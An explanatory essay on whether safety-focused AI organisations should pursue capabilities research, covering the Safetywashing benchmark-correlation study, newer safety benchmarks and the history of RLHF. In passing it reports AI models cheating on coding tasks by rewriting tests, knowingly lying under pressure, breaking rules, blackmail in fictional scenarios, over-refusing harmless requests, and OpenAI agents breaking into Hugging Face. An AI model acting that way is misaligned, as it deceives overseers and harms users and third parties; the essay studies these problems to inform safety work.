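# Should safety-focused AI organisations do capabilities research and change how they judge projects?

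## The two questions and the organisations they concern

AI safety research aims to make harm from artificial intelligence less likely. Some of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable AI models, and some in organisations dedicated to it, including nonprofits, small companies and a government institute. People in these dedicated organisations disagree about how much their organisations should become like the model-building companies.

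A nonprofit of thirty people could spend the next year making AI models better at open-ended reasoning (reasoning about questions that no experiment or proof can settle), hoping that the improved models will help with safety research. Or it could study how existing models fail, for example by misleading users, flattering them, or behaving differently because they recognise a test. With so few people, it probably cannot do both well.

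The reasoning project has a real counterpart. In August 2026, four researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and two at Anthropic, a company that builds AI models, published a set of tests for what they call conceptual reasoning. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) argues that once AI systems can do risk-reducing work as well as human experts, they may produce far more of it than people do unaided. It would then matter a great deal whether AI systems reach that point before they develop dangerous capabilities. The largest test compares a model's ratings of 1,461 arguments, on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, with researchers' ratings. Two smaller tests check whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent and how well it handles decision theory. On a combined scale where random guessing scores 0, the best model reached 73.6, against an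 estimated practical ceiling of about 91. The team wants these tests because it wants models to improve at conceptual reasoning, though the tests do not by themselves improve any model.

The LessWrong post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues against projects of this family and includes a Redwood project among its examples. Its author suspects that the same weakness in messy reasoning also slows the companies' ordinary research, so fixing it would speed up everything. The author also thinks that trust is scarcer than skill, and that an AI system good at safety research is of little use if nobody can rely on its honesty. To the author, work on models' awareness of being tested looks like a less risky use of the same year. The post argues that the reasoning work is a bad bet when other work looks equally promising, but does not claim that it is certainly harmful.

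### Why the questions are separate

The nonprofit has two decisions to make that are easy to confuse. The *capabilities question* is whether to do research that makes AI systems more capable. The *standards question* is whether to choose, continue, stop and judge projects as a frontier developer would. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

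Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they ask whether a well-defined measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was interesting or a hypothesis fits the data. In conceptual research, they can't rely on experiments or formal proof. Much capabilities research is the number-go-up kind. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a practical guide for researchers, similarly notes that rising scores on standard tests drive most papers in the field and that economic value brings in the funding. So reviewers using developers' standards would ask whether a score went up, whether the method works on the newest models and whether a product team would want it.

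An organisation can do capabilities research without adopting those standards. Suppose the thirty-person nonprofit takes on the reasoning project and finds a training method that improves reasoning in every field, including the design of better AI models. A frontier developer would consider that a major success and put more people on the project. The nonprofit wanted a gain that helps safety work in particular, so it may have good reason to stop the project and keep the method private.

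An organisation can also adopt a developer's standard for judging projects without doing capabilities research. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, is building tools to monitor AI coding agents, programs that write and run software with little supervision. These tools do not make the agents more capable. But an organisation that uses customer uptake to decide which monitor to work on for another year is judging its projects as a developer would.

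Some proposals come closer to capabilities research. BlueDot Impact's *Give AI companies something to aim* suggests that safety organisations write measurable targets for developers to hit, such as skill in using TransformerLens, a software library for studying a model's internals. This uses developers' interest in scores and does raise a capability, but BlueDot Impact picked that capability because it should help safety researchers without improving general ability.

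### Terms

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce, defines *training* as the process by which a model learns from data. A computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, in response to examples. Training starts with *pre-training*, the longest and most expensive stage, in which the model picks up patterns from very large amounts of data. In *post-training*, developers then refine the model's abilities and behaviour, for example by training it further on selected examples or rewarding good answers. The report finds that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training. This is one reason why the capabilities question is practical for small organisations, which could never pay for pre-training at the frontier.

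A *benchmark* is a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, usually with a numerical score. *Evaluation* is a broader term for any systematic assessment of a model's performance, abilities, weaknesses or likely effects, before or after release. *Interpretability* is how well people can understand a model's inner workings, and researchers also use the word for work to improve that understanding.

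*Capabilities research* is research whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. *Safety research* is research whose main effect is to make harm from AI systems less likely at a given level of capability. These definitions classify research by its effect, but others use its purpose. For example, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, covers technical work "intended to prevent" future systems from having large unintended bad effects. The choice matters because a project meant to improve safety can mainly have some other effect. Purpose is more practical to use, since people know it at the outset but may not learn the effect until years later.

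A *capability externality* is a gain in general AI capability that comes as a side effect of safety research. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers meant it to align models with human wishes, but it also made the models more capable.

*Differential progress* means advancing safety by more than the dangerous capabilities it must keep up with. Suppose, for illustration, that without intervention AI systems will be able to do most safety research in 36 months and to cause a catastrophe in 30. A project that brings the first date forward by ten months and the second by two would change them to 26 and 28 months, so the safety capability would arrive two months before the dangerous one instead of six months after it. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny adopt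 an aim of this kind in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, and they accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. But in the example, everyone whose progress depends on calendar time, such as people campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify who is using how much computing power, loses two months.

*Independent research* is safety research in which no frontier developer decides the questions, the methods or what gets published. Such research can still receive some kinds of help from developers. METR, which measures what AI models can do, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier companies' employees, but it uses a significant quantity of free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. It is harder to say how much help an organisation can take before the developer is, in effect, making the decisions.

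### The organisations

Here, a *safety-focused organisation* means any body whose stated main purpose is to reduce risks from advanced AI. These bodies differ widely in legal form and funding, and there is no reason to expect one answer to suit them all.

Research nonprofits have the freest choice. Redwood Research, in Berkeley, introduced the field of AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work out of AI systems safely even if those systems are trying to subvert the people in charge. FAR.AI's work includes studying how much a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. Neither line of research depends on shareholders or a product launch. Nonprofits like these have to justify capabilities research almost entirely by what it does for safety, because they have no revenue to justify it.

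Evaluators test models and report what they find. METR is a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware, according to its *Privacy Notice*. It concentrates on how well AI systems can act on their own and how much they could speed up AI research. Elizabeth Barnes, who leads METR, says part of its role is to independently assess developers' arguments that their models are safe. An evaluator that helped make a model more capable would then be evaluating some of its own work, which is a fairly strong reason for evaluators not to do capabilities research.

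Even an evaluator that never trains a model faces the capabilities question. In *Measuring is not enough anymore*, someone who built one of the tasks in METR's test suite is now less proud of that work, given how people have read research on general capabilities. On that view, a measurement can contribute to progress as well as warn about it, so evaluators ought to ask who will use each result and for what.

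Apollo Research is also an evaluator, and focuses particularly on scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. It now has investors and a product team that it keeps separate from its research. It has also reserved two seats on its planned board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first.

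So Apollo is also one of the companies selling safety tools. Luthien is another safety organisation turning itself into a public benefit corporation. Its charter allows for a director whose job is to guard the mission, but Luthien has postponed the appointment without setting a deadline. For now, its founders protect the mission through shares that carry seven times the normal voting rights. The standards question is only partly open for companies that sell safety tools. Customers have to want the tools, so at least one of the developers' tests already applies, but each company can still decide how much of its research has to pass that test.

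Public institutes answer to governments. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, evaluates models, funds outside research and runs the *International AI Safety Report* jointly with a Canadian research institute. METR lists the institute among its funders. In a foreword to the report, the responsible minister, Kanishka Narayan, counts the institute among those that "drive innovative AI research forward", and he hopes AI will bring growth as well as security. Such an institute cannot decide alone whether to do capabilities research, because ministers may want it to support both growth and security.

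Other organisations are AI developers founded on a safety mission. Arb Research lists Anthropic as a privately held public benefit corporation with more than a dozen safety teams. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, is far more secretive. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), written by a contractor who spent part of the spring mapping the field, reports that the company has raised $3 billion and published only a 217-word statement and a link for job applicants. These companies chose to do capabilities research when they were founded. The question of standards remains open, since each company can hold its safety teams to the same tests as its product teams or to different ones. An organisation can also move from one kind to another. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explains that a foundation now controls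 a public benefit corporation that does the commercial work.

### Why the questions are sharper in late 2026

Developers now use AI agents in their own research, so improving how well models reason can speed up development of the next model. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because their results are easier to check. Its author spent about a week on the forecast and calls it highly uncertain. Outside organisations have also moved closer to developers' daily work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated and published their report on 26 August. A month later, Apollo Research argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the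 incident, which arose much earlier in development. It called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. In their daily work, such evaluators would see methods for making models more capable, so they would do well to decide beforehand whether to help with them.

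## How to tell safety research from capabilities research

An organisation that wants to avoid some or all capabilities research has to recognise it before a project starts. Four tests can help, based on what the researcher intends, whether the work makes models more capable, how much it improves safety compared with capability, and whether frontier developers would have done it anyway.

The tests often give conflicting results. One hard case is a benchmark of dangerous abilities, such as a set of questions that measures how much a model knows about making biological weapons. Another is an interpretability tool that safety researchers use to look for signs of deception inside a model, and that engineers use to find out why a model makes mistakes. A third is a training method that stops models from cheating on coding tasks, where a model asked to fix a faulty program may instead rewrite the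 tests the program has to pass.

### The researcher's intention

The test of intention is easy to apply, but capabilities research can pass it without anyone lying about their motives. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, describe how capability gains come to look like safety gains. People tend to treat anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety work. Companies report flattering safety scores to improve their image, and researchers word grant applications to suit the funder.

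All three hard cases pass a test of intention if a safety team does the work. But the same interpretability tool would fail if a product team built and published it, even though its effects would be the same. Intention is more useful for predicting what a team will do later, such as whether it would keep private a result that turned out to speed up development.

### The effect on capability

One could instead ask whether the work makes any model more capable. This is closer to what people worry about, but the answer is often unclear. The forum post *Alignment and capabilities* points out that alignment often means getting a system to do what its user intends. People intend a chess program to win, so a program that wins more often is both better aligned and more capable. The post also mentions a 2018 proposal to make AI systems safer by having them debate each other; debate also improved accuracy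 at classifying images.

In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) thinks the confusion comes from using "alignment" and "capability" to sort research. He sees them mainly as properties of AI systems and considers the distinction much less useful for research. For example, a model may be able to write malware but refuse to, and a single training method can change both the ability and the refusal.

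The benchmark of dangerous abilities doesn't change any model, but a developer could train models to score higher on it. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post to *Safetywashing*, distinguishes diagnostic benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached some threshold, from "hill-climbing" benchmarks, which give researchers a score to improve. The same questions can serve either purpose, so the effect depends on who gets them. It also depends on the direction of scoring. When Ren and colleagues analysed a test of weapons knowledge, they gave higher scores to models that knew less, which rewards teams for removing the knowledge.

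The interpretability tool doesn't change any model by itself either. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* lists debugging and certifying models among the possible uses of such tools, and debugging affects capability only through the engineers who do it. Any gain would appear months later as somewhat faster progress, which would be hard to separate from the effects of everything else the company had done.

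With the coding method, the measured effect could have the wrong sign. A model that rewrites the tests gets credit for programs it never repaired. If training stops the cheating, the model's score may fall even as it produces more working code. A team that looked only at the score would wrongly conclude that the training had made the model less capable.

Rejecting every project that advances capabilities would rule out a lot of useful safety work, so it seems better to weigh each project's safety benefits against its capability gains.

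### The safety-capabilities ratio

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capability, which they loosely call the safety-capabilities ratio. They compare two ways to improve model A's score on a measure of safety. One produces model B, which is safer but no more capable, and the other produces model C, which is both safer and more capable. They consider model B the clearer improvement because intelligence has mixed effects on safety. A more intelligent model can avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it.

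The paper gives no formula for this ratio. A literal ratio of safety gain to capability gain is undefined for model B, because its capability gain is zero. For model C, rescaling either score changes the result. The ratio is best read as a request to report both effects together.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest a stricter rule for cautious researchers: avoid general capability gains altogether. They reason that safety research should improve safety by more than would have happened by default. Plenty of people already work on capabilities, and safety researchers can use their results. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the rule to truthfulness, which includes accuracy, honesty and calibration (having the right amount of confidence in one's answers). Because accuracy is a general capability, they steer safety researchers towards honesty and calibration. They also warn against training models on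 people's preferences about everyday tasks, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does, because people prefer smarter models.

To check a method, a researcher measures how much it improves the safety goal and how it affects a measure of general capability. The paper's example is anomaly detection, where a model has to recognise inputs unlike those it learned from. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones are better at this. But some methods improve anomaly detection without much change in accuracy, so they make a model safer than its accuracy alone would.

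The procedure suits the coding method. A team can record how often the model cheats, then score it on tasks whose tests it cannot edit. If the second score rises, the method breaks the stricter rule, though it may still improve the balance. The interpretability tool would need a different trial, in which some engineers debug with the tool and others without it. The benchmark of dangerous abilities has no model to compare before and after, and its builders can only forecast how people will use it.

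### The *Safetywashing* study

Measuring a method's effects on both safety and capabilities does not show how much of the safety gain would have happened without the method. If scores on a safety benchmark usually improve as models become more capable, part of the gain would have come with the next model anyway. Ren and colleagues investigated which safety benchmarks have this problem.

They began with a table of 26 chat models and their scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that its average across models was 0 and its variance was 1, which stopped any benchmark from counting for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Each model's weighted sum became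 its capability score:

capability score = (weight 1 × rescaled score 1) + (weight 2 × rescaled score 2) + … + (weight 12 × rescaled score 12)

This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the table. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, for example, and the far smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

Next they arranged each safety benchmark so that a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is +1 if the models rank in the same order for safety and capability, −1 if the order is reversed, and close to 0 if the rankings are mostly unrelated. The team repeated the calculation using the computing power spent on training instead of the capability score, for the 21 models where they could find or estimate it, and got similar results for most benchmarks.

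The team treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
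| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
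| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report better results on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and call this safety progress without having done any work specifically on safety.

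A benchmark's topic was not enough to predict its correlation. Among tests of robustness to adversaries, ANLI, a language test built from examples that fooled earlier models, had a correlation of 0.82, while the tests of resistance to jailbreaks had negative correlations. For calibration, the result depended on the formula. The Brier score, a common measure that combines calibration with accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, but a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

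Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. They advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models will not solve. They also say that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random, for example, would have a correlation near zero.

### Results on newer models

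The models in *Safetywashing* are several generations old. Research from 2025 and 2026 still supports the paper's main warning, but gives less reason to trust any particular figure in the table.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy, as Ren and colleagues had suggested, by testing whether models knowingly make false statements under pressure. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power got more facts right but tended to be less honest (the correlation between computing power and honesty was −0.60). *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how readily models take dangerous actions, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. Neither result supports the hope that making models more capable will also make them safer.

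*Safetywashing* compared many unrelated models, but one can also compare larger and smaller models from the same family. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents break rules to reach a target, which is similar to cheating on a coding task. In the gpt-oss family, the larger model was unsafe in 12.5% of cases where the smaller one was safe, and the reverse happened in 5%. In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one was not, and the reverse happened in 1.2%. Relying on scale to reduce rule-breaking would therefore have worked in the Qwen3.6 family but not in the gpt-oss family.

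*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which is about human rights in people's everyday circumstances, found that scale did little to improve harm avoidance in either of the model families it compared. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 but lowered the harm-avoidance score by 0.09. Moving from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro raised capability by 0.61 and harm avoidance by only 0.11.

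The choice of models can also change a correlation greatly. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. One of these, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell from records of an agent's actions if they were safe. On the first nine models, the ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation fell to 0.16. Wang and colleagues also compared a combined knowledge score with how well models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 for 21 models and −0.16 for 40, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true figure may not have changed. The *Safetywashing* correlations are based on 26 models, so they could also change with a different set of models.

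Safety is also hard to reduce to a single score for the safety-capabilities ratio. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for common factors behind 192 models' scores on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the differences between models. Three factors, for strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness and harm that depends on context, explained 77%. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones. A method that makes models refuse more could therefore look like a safety gain on one benchmark and a loss on another, so a team should choose its safety measures before it sees the results.

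*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives each risk its own exponent rather than reaching a general verdict. The exponent is below 1 if the burden of controlling that risk grows more slowly than capability, and above 1 if it grows faster. Separate exponents seem right, given how much the answers differ between risks. A safety organisation therefore needs a separate estimate for each problem it might work on.

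### A worked example

Here is how such an estimate could change the assessment of a project. All the numbers are invented. A new training method raises a model's safety score by 10 points and its score on a capability index by 4. Across existing models, those that are 4 points more capable usually score 6 points higher on safety, or 1.5 safety points for each capability point. The differential gain is the part that greater capability does not account for:

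differential gain = 10 − (1.5 × 4) = 4

Only 4 of the 10 points are differential, because a developer could have expected the other 6 from any improvement that raised capability by the same amount. Dividing 10 by 4 would not show this, since the result would be 2.5 whether or not safety usually improves with capability.

A second method raises safety by 5 points and leaves capability unchanged. Its safety gain is half as large, but its differential gain is 5, slightly more than the first method's. It also satisfies the stricter rule.

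This calculation requires an estimate of how many safety points usually come with a capability point. A correlation doesn't provide that, because it measures only how closely two rankings agree. A commenter raised a similar issue under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, and a member of the study's team agreed that it matters. If all models score nearly the same on a safety benchmark, a high correlation is less worrying, because a method aimed at safety could still make a noticeable difference.

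The formula also fails for problems that get worse with capability, such as sycophancy and dangerous knowledge. Suppose models that are 4 points more capable usually score 6 points lower on safety. The same method now has a differential gain of 10 + 6 = 16. Its gain would have been 10 if it had left capability unchanged, so it scores 6 points higher for making the model more capable. For these problems, researchers would do better to report the plain safety gain and count the capability gain against the method.

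### Objections to relying on correlations

A correlation across models does not show what any one project causes. Newer models are usually more capable, and their developers have usually done more safety work on them, so the two scores could rise together even if capability contributed nothing to safety. Another commenter on the companion post made this objection and added that the choice of models could change a correlation. The team member who replied accepted that the correlations are not causal but defended them as a practical starting point for guessing which problems will persist, without expecting them to hold for every future model.

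In the worked example, this could mean the method deserves more credit. Perhaps only 2 of the 6 points come from capability, and the other 4 come from safety training that developers happened to add to their newer models. The differential gain would then be 8. To find out, a team could apply its method to one copy of a model, raise the capability of another copy by the same amount in some ordinary way, and compare the safety of the two. This is more work than looking up a correlation, but it measures the differential gain of the team's own method. Correlations are better suited to the earlier choice of which problem to work on.

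Another objection is that a problem may need work now even if larger models will eventually solve it. People already rely on current models, and a ranking doesn't show whether any of them is safe enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe reliability in "nines", so a system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine and one that succeeds 99.99% of the time has four. Safety could rise perfectly in step with capability, from 90% to 95% to 99%, and still be far too low for a task that needs four nines. I don't think the advice to leave such problems to scale answers this objection, unless scale will also provide the needed reliability before someone depends on it.

 

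Correlations also change over time. The companion post says that TruthfulQA tracked capability less closely among weaker models than among later ones, and predicts that sycophancy may also come to track capability more closely. A funder who dropped or took up a topic because of one year's correlation would need to check again with the next generation of models.

The hardest objection to answer by measurement is that a project's largest effect may come years later. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves argue against requiring a direct link between a piece of research and a particular failure. Research can also change which problems a field takes seriously, or make a safety feature cheap enough for a later developer to include. They cite an estimate from a report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of safety-critical decisions happen early in a system's development. Early work could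 therefore matter a lot without improving any current score.

Ngo's proposed markers of valuable research are useful here because they do not depend on an immediate gain. *Defining alignment research* favours work on worst-case behaviour, which is rare and therefore hard to study, and work that helps people understand neural networks in a principled way. But that understanding may eventually help people build more capable networks, so a team that claims distant safety benefits should also count distant capability gains.

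### Whether developers would have done it anyway

The remaining test compares the world with the project to the world without it. Developers have good commercial reasons to fix some safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect them to neglect problems that involve values markets overlook, harm many people outside the company, or pose dangers that are rare or far in the future. Those are better problems for an independent organisation to work on.

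Cheating on coding tasks is mostly a problem that developers want to solve, since customers notice when their software doesn't work. Suppose a safety organisation publishes a method to prevent such cheating that developers would have found eight months later. It has brought both the safety benefit and any capability benefit forward by eight months. If the organisation discounts the capability gain because it was coming anyway, it should discount the safety benefit equally, unless there is a reason to think that developers would have delivered one much sooner than the other.

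There often is such a reason. Developers would probably fix the cheating that customers can see before the cheating that gets past every test. They would build interpretability tools for debugging before tools that help an outside auditor find deception. They test for dangerous abilities themselves, but they have a stake in the results, so an independent benchmark is useful even if it tests for the same abilities.

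This test requires guessing what other people plan to do, and a team that wants to go ahead can easily guess in its own favour. The team can reduce this bias by asking developers what they are already working on and by writing down its forecast before it starts.

### Applying the tests to a real decision

The most defensible standard combines the ratio with the comparison to what developers would have done. A project counts as safety research if it is likely to leave safety further ahead of dangerous capability than it would have been at the same date without the project. A small pilot on a single model can measure the immediate effects, preferably with several safety scores. Later effects still require judgement, and the team's intentions matter most there because somebody will have to decide whether to publish the work, restrict it or stop.

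By this standard, the benchmark of dangerous abilities is safety research if its builders can keep developers from training on it and know which decision the results would inform. The interpretability tool is harder to classify. A version designed for auditors, and tested on how well it finds deliberately planted misbehaviour, is much easier to justify as safety research than a general tool that mostly saves engineers time. A general method against cheating on coding tasks is probably best left to developers. A safety organisation could add more by working on the cheating that neither customers nor automatic tests detect, and it should check that its method reduces that cheating and doesn't just teach the model to hide it better.

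## What happened when alignment researchers advanced capabilities

The best-documented case on which to try these tests is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers who wanted to make AI safe began developing it at OpenAI in 2017. Five years later it helped turn a language model into ChatGPT, which drew public attention and a great deal of money to AI. Two people who worked at OpenAI have since written about this history, and they disagree. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends the work he led. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, counts it among the ways safety researchers advanced AI capabilities. Both rely heavily on their own recollections.

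### How training on human feedback works

After pre-training, a language model is good at continuing text but not at following instructions. Someone who asks it to explain gravity to a child may get back a list of similar requests, because web pages contain many such lists. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to answer the request. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to new languages, lists the three stages of RLHF as supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning.

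In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. Next, the model writes several answers to the same request and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these rankings. Developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

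probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the two answers have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the probability is 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made.

In the last stage, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation, which one of its researchers, John Schulman, had pioneered. Nobody has to read the new answers, so a modest number of human comparisons can guide a lot of training.

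The reward model only approximates human judgement, though. If developers push the language model too hard towards high scores, it learns to write answers that score well but that people dislike. A team at OpenAI measured this effect while training models to summarise text. According to a comment under Ngo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of Christiano's wider approach, was pleased with the measurement because the team had thought in advance about how its method might fail. So at least some of this work was research into how RLHF fails.

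### From the first experiments to InstructGPT

Christiano did not expect simple RLHF to be enough for very powerful AI systems, because people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well, and a model could behave well in training and then cause harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. He was more interested in remedies such as debate between AI systems, but these also require a model to learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that was impractical. He wanted to show that simple RLHF worked so that people would start on the harder problems.

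He joined OpenAI full time in 2017. At first he considered using feedback from an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. The early experiments taught software agents simple behaviours in toy environments. A prototype with language models in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who also joined in 2017, started a larger team in 2018 to try again, and the team finished its first language project in 2019.

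When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over what Filan (2021) calls the language model alignment team. The team improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe then led the effort to apply it to the models OpenAI was selling, which produced InstructGPT.

Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built versions of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and asked human labellers to compare their answers with GPT-3's. The labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points), or 71% (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

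The small InstructGPT had gone through all three stages, with some of the original pre-training mixed into the last one, while the large GPT-3 it beat had gone through none. The team did have a 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning, but used it as the baseline, recording how often labellers preferred each of the other models to it. Ngo appears to confuse this baseline with the GPT-3 that lost, and cites the result against Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. The result shows what the whole procedure added to GPT-3, but not how much reinforcement learning added to imitation.

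Ngo reports another concern, from Barnes of METR, that InstructGPT may have learned to please labellers in particular because it was trained on their preferences. Ngo first thought this made little difference, but later accepted in a comment that it could greatly reduce the apparent hundredfold advantage.

Even a much smaller advantage would be worth money, because small models cost less to run and users will pay for a model that does what they intend.

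### WebGPT and ChatGPT

By 2021 Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let GPT models browse the internet. Ngo recalls Schulman persuading several safety-minded researchers to join him by arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling everyone involved that this was a bad argument. The commenter had a point, since browsing improves a model's accuracy rather than its honesty.

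A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". It kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF, but left out the browsing, which was unreliable. Ngo understands that it also inherited much of WebGPT's code and ideas from InstructGPT. OpenAI released it in November 2022. A Reuters report, quoted in a comment on Christiano's post, gave an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January, faster growth than any earlier consumer application.

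### The safety case for larger models

RLHF works better on a model that can understand what people want from it. Ngo reports that Amodei used this as a reason to build larger language models. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving gave the writer Sebastian Mallaby a more practical account, saying that his team decided to make the models stronger after struggling to get them to follow instructions.

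Not every safety researcher supported scaling up GPT-2; Christiano told Ngo that he had not. Amodei later led the expansion of GPT-3's training to 10,000 graphics processors. Ngo believes that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China, so safety was probably only one of his reasons.

Amodei's team also worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a language model will improve with more parameters, data and computing power. Developers can use these laws to estimate what an expensive training run will achieve before paying for it. Ngo thinks the scaling laws paper did a lot to convince academics that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was plausible. That might have brought more people into safety research, but it also showed competitors where to invest.

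The safety case for doing the research is clearer than any safety case for publishing it, because Ngo cites no safety reason that the team gave for publishing. He first criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold the paper back, but withdrew the criticism after one commenter pointed to evidence that OpenAI had withheld it for about six months and another reported hearing that Amodei had opposed publication.

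### DeepMind and Anthropic

Shane Legg gave talks about the risks of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind. When Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, Legg had recently founded one team to work on AGI safety and another to work towards AGI by training agents in virtual worlds. Some of Ngo's friends there nicknamed the AGI team the "danger team".

DeepMind's leaders paid little attention to language models until Irving came from OpenAI. He knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. According to Mallaby, whom Ngo quotes, Irving could not tell his new colleagues this directly, but he urged them to catch up. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot that used RLHF and later proved important for Gemini, the company's main family of models. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had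 doubted that RLHF would work, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

People at DeepMind argued that good safety research needed larger language models. Some also argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents that learn by reinforcement learning. Ngo doubts that they were sincere, because anyone afraid of reinforcement learning had a strong reason not to pioneer RLHF. That is some evidence, but they could consistently have thought that a little reinforcement learning is fairly safe for a model that has already learned from human writing, while still fearing an agent that learns everything by reinforcement learning.

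Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. In its first paper, the company set out to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. It argued that most alignment work had been narrow or speculative, and that language models now allowed researchers to work on the problem directly. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed to be made safer, and that Anthropic was inventing one so that it would have something to align. The resulting assistant was the predecessor of Claude, Anthropic's commercial model. Anthropic then used RLHF, and later replaced some of the human feedback with feedback from AI models.

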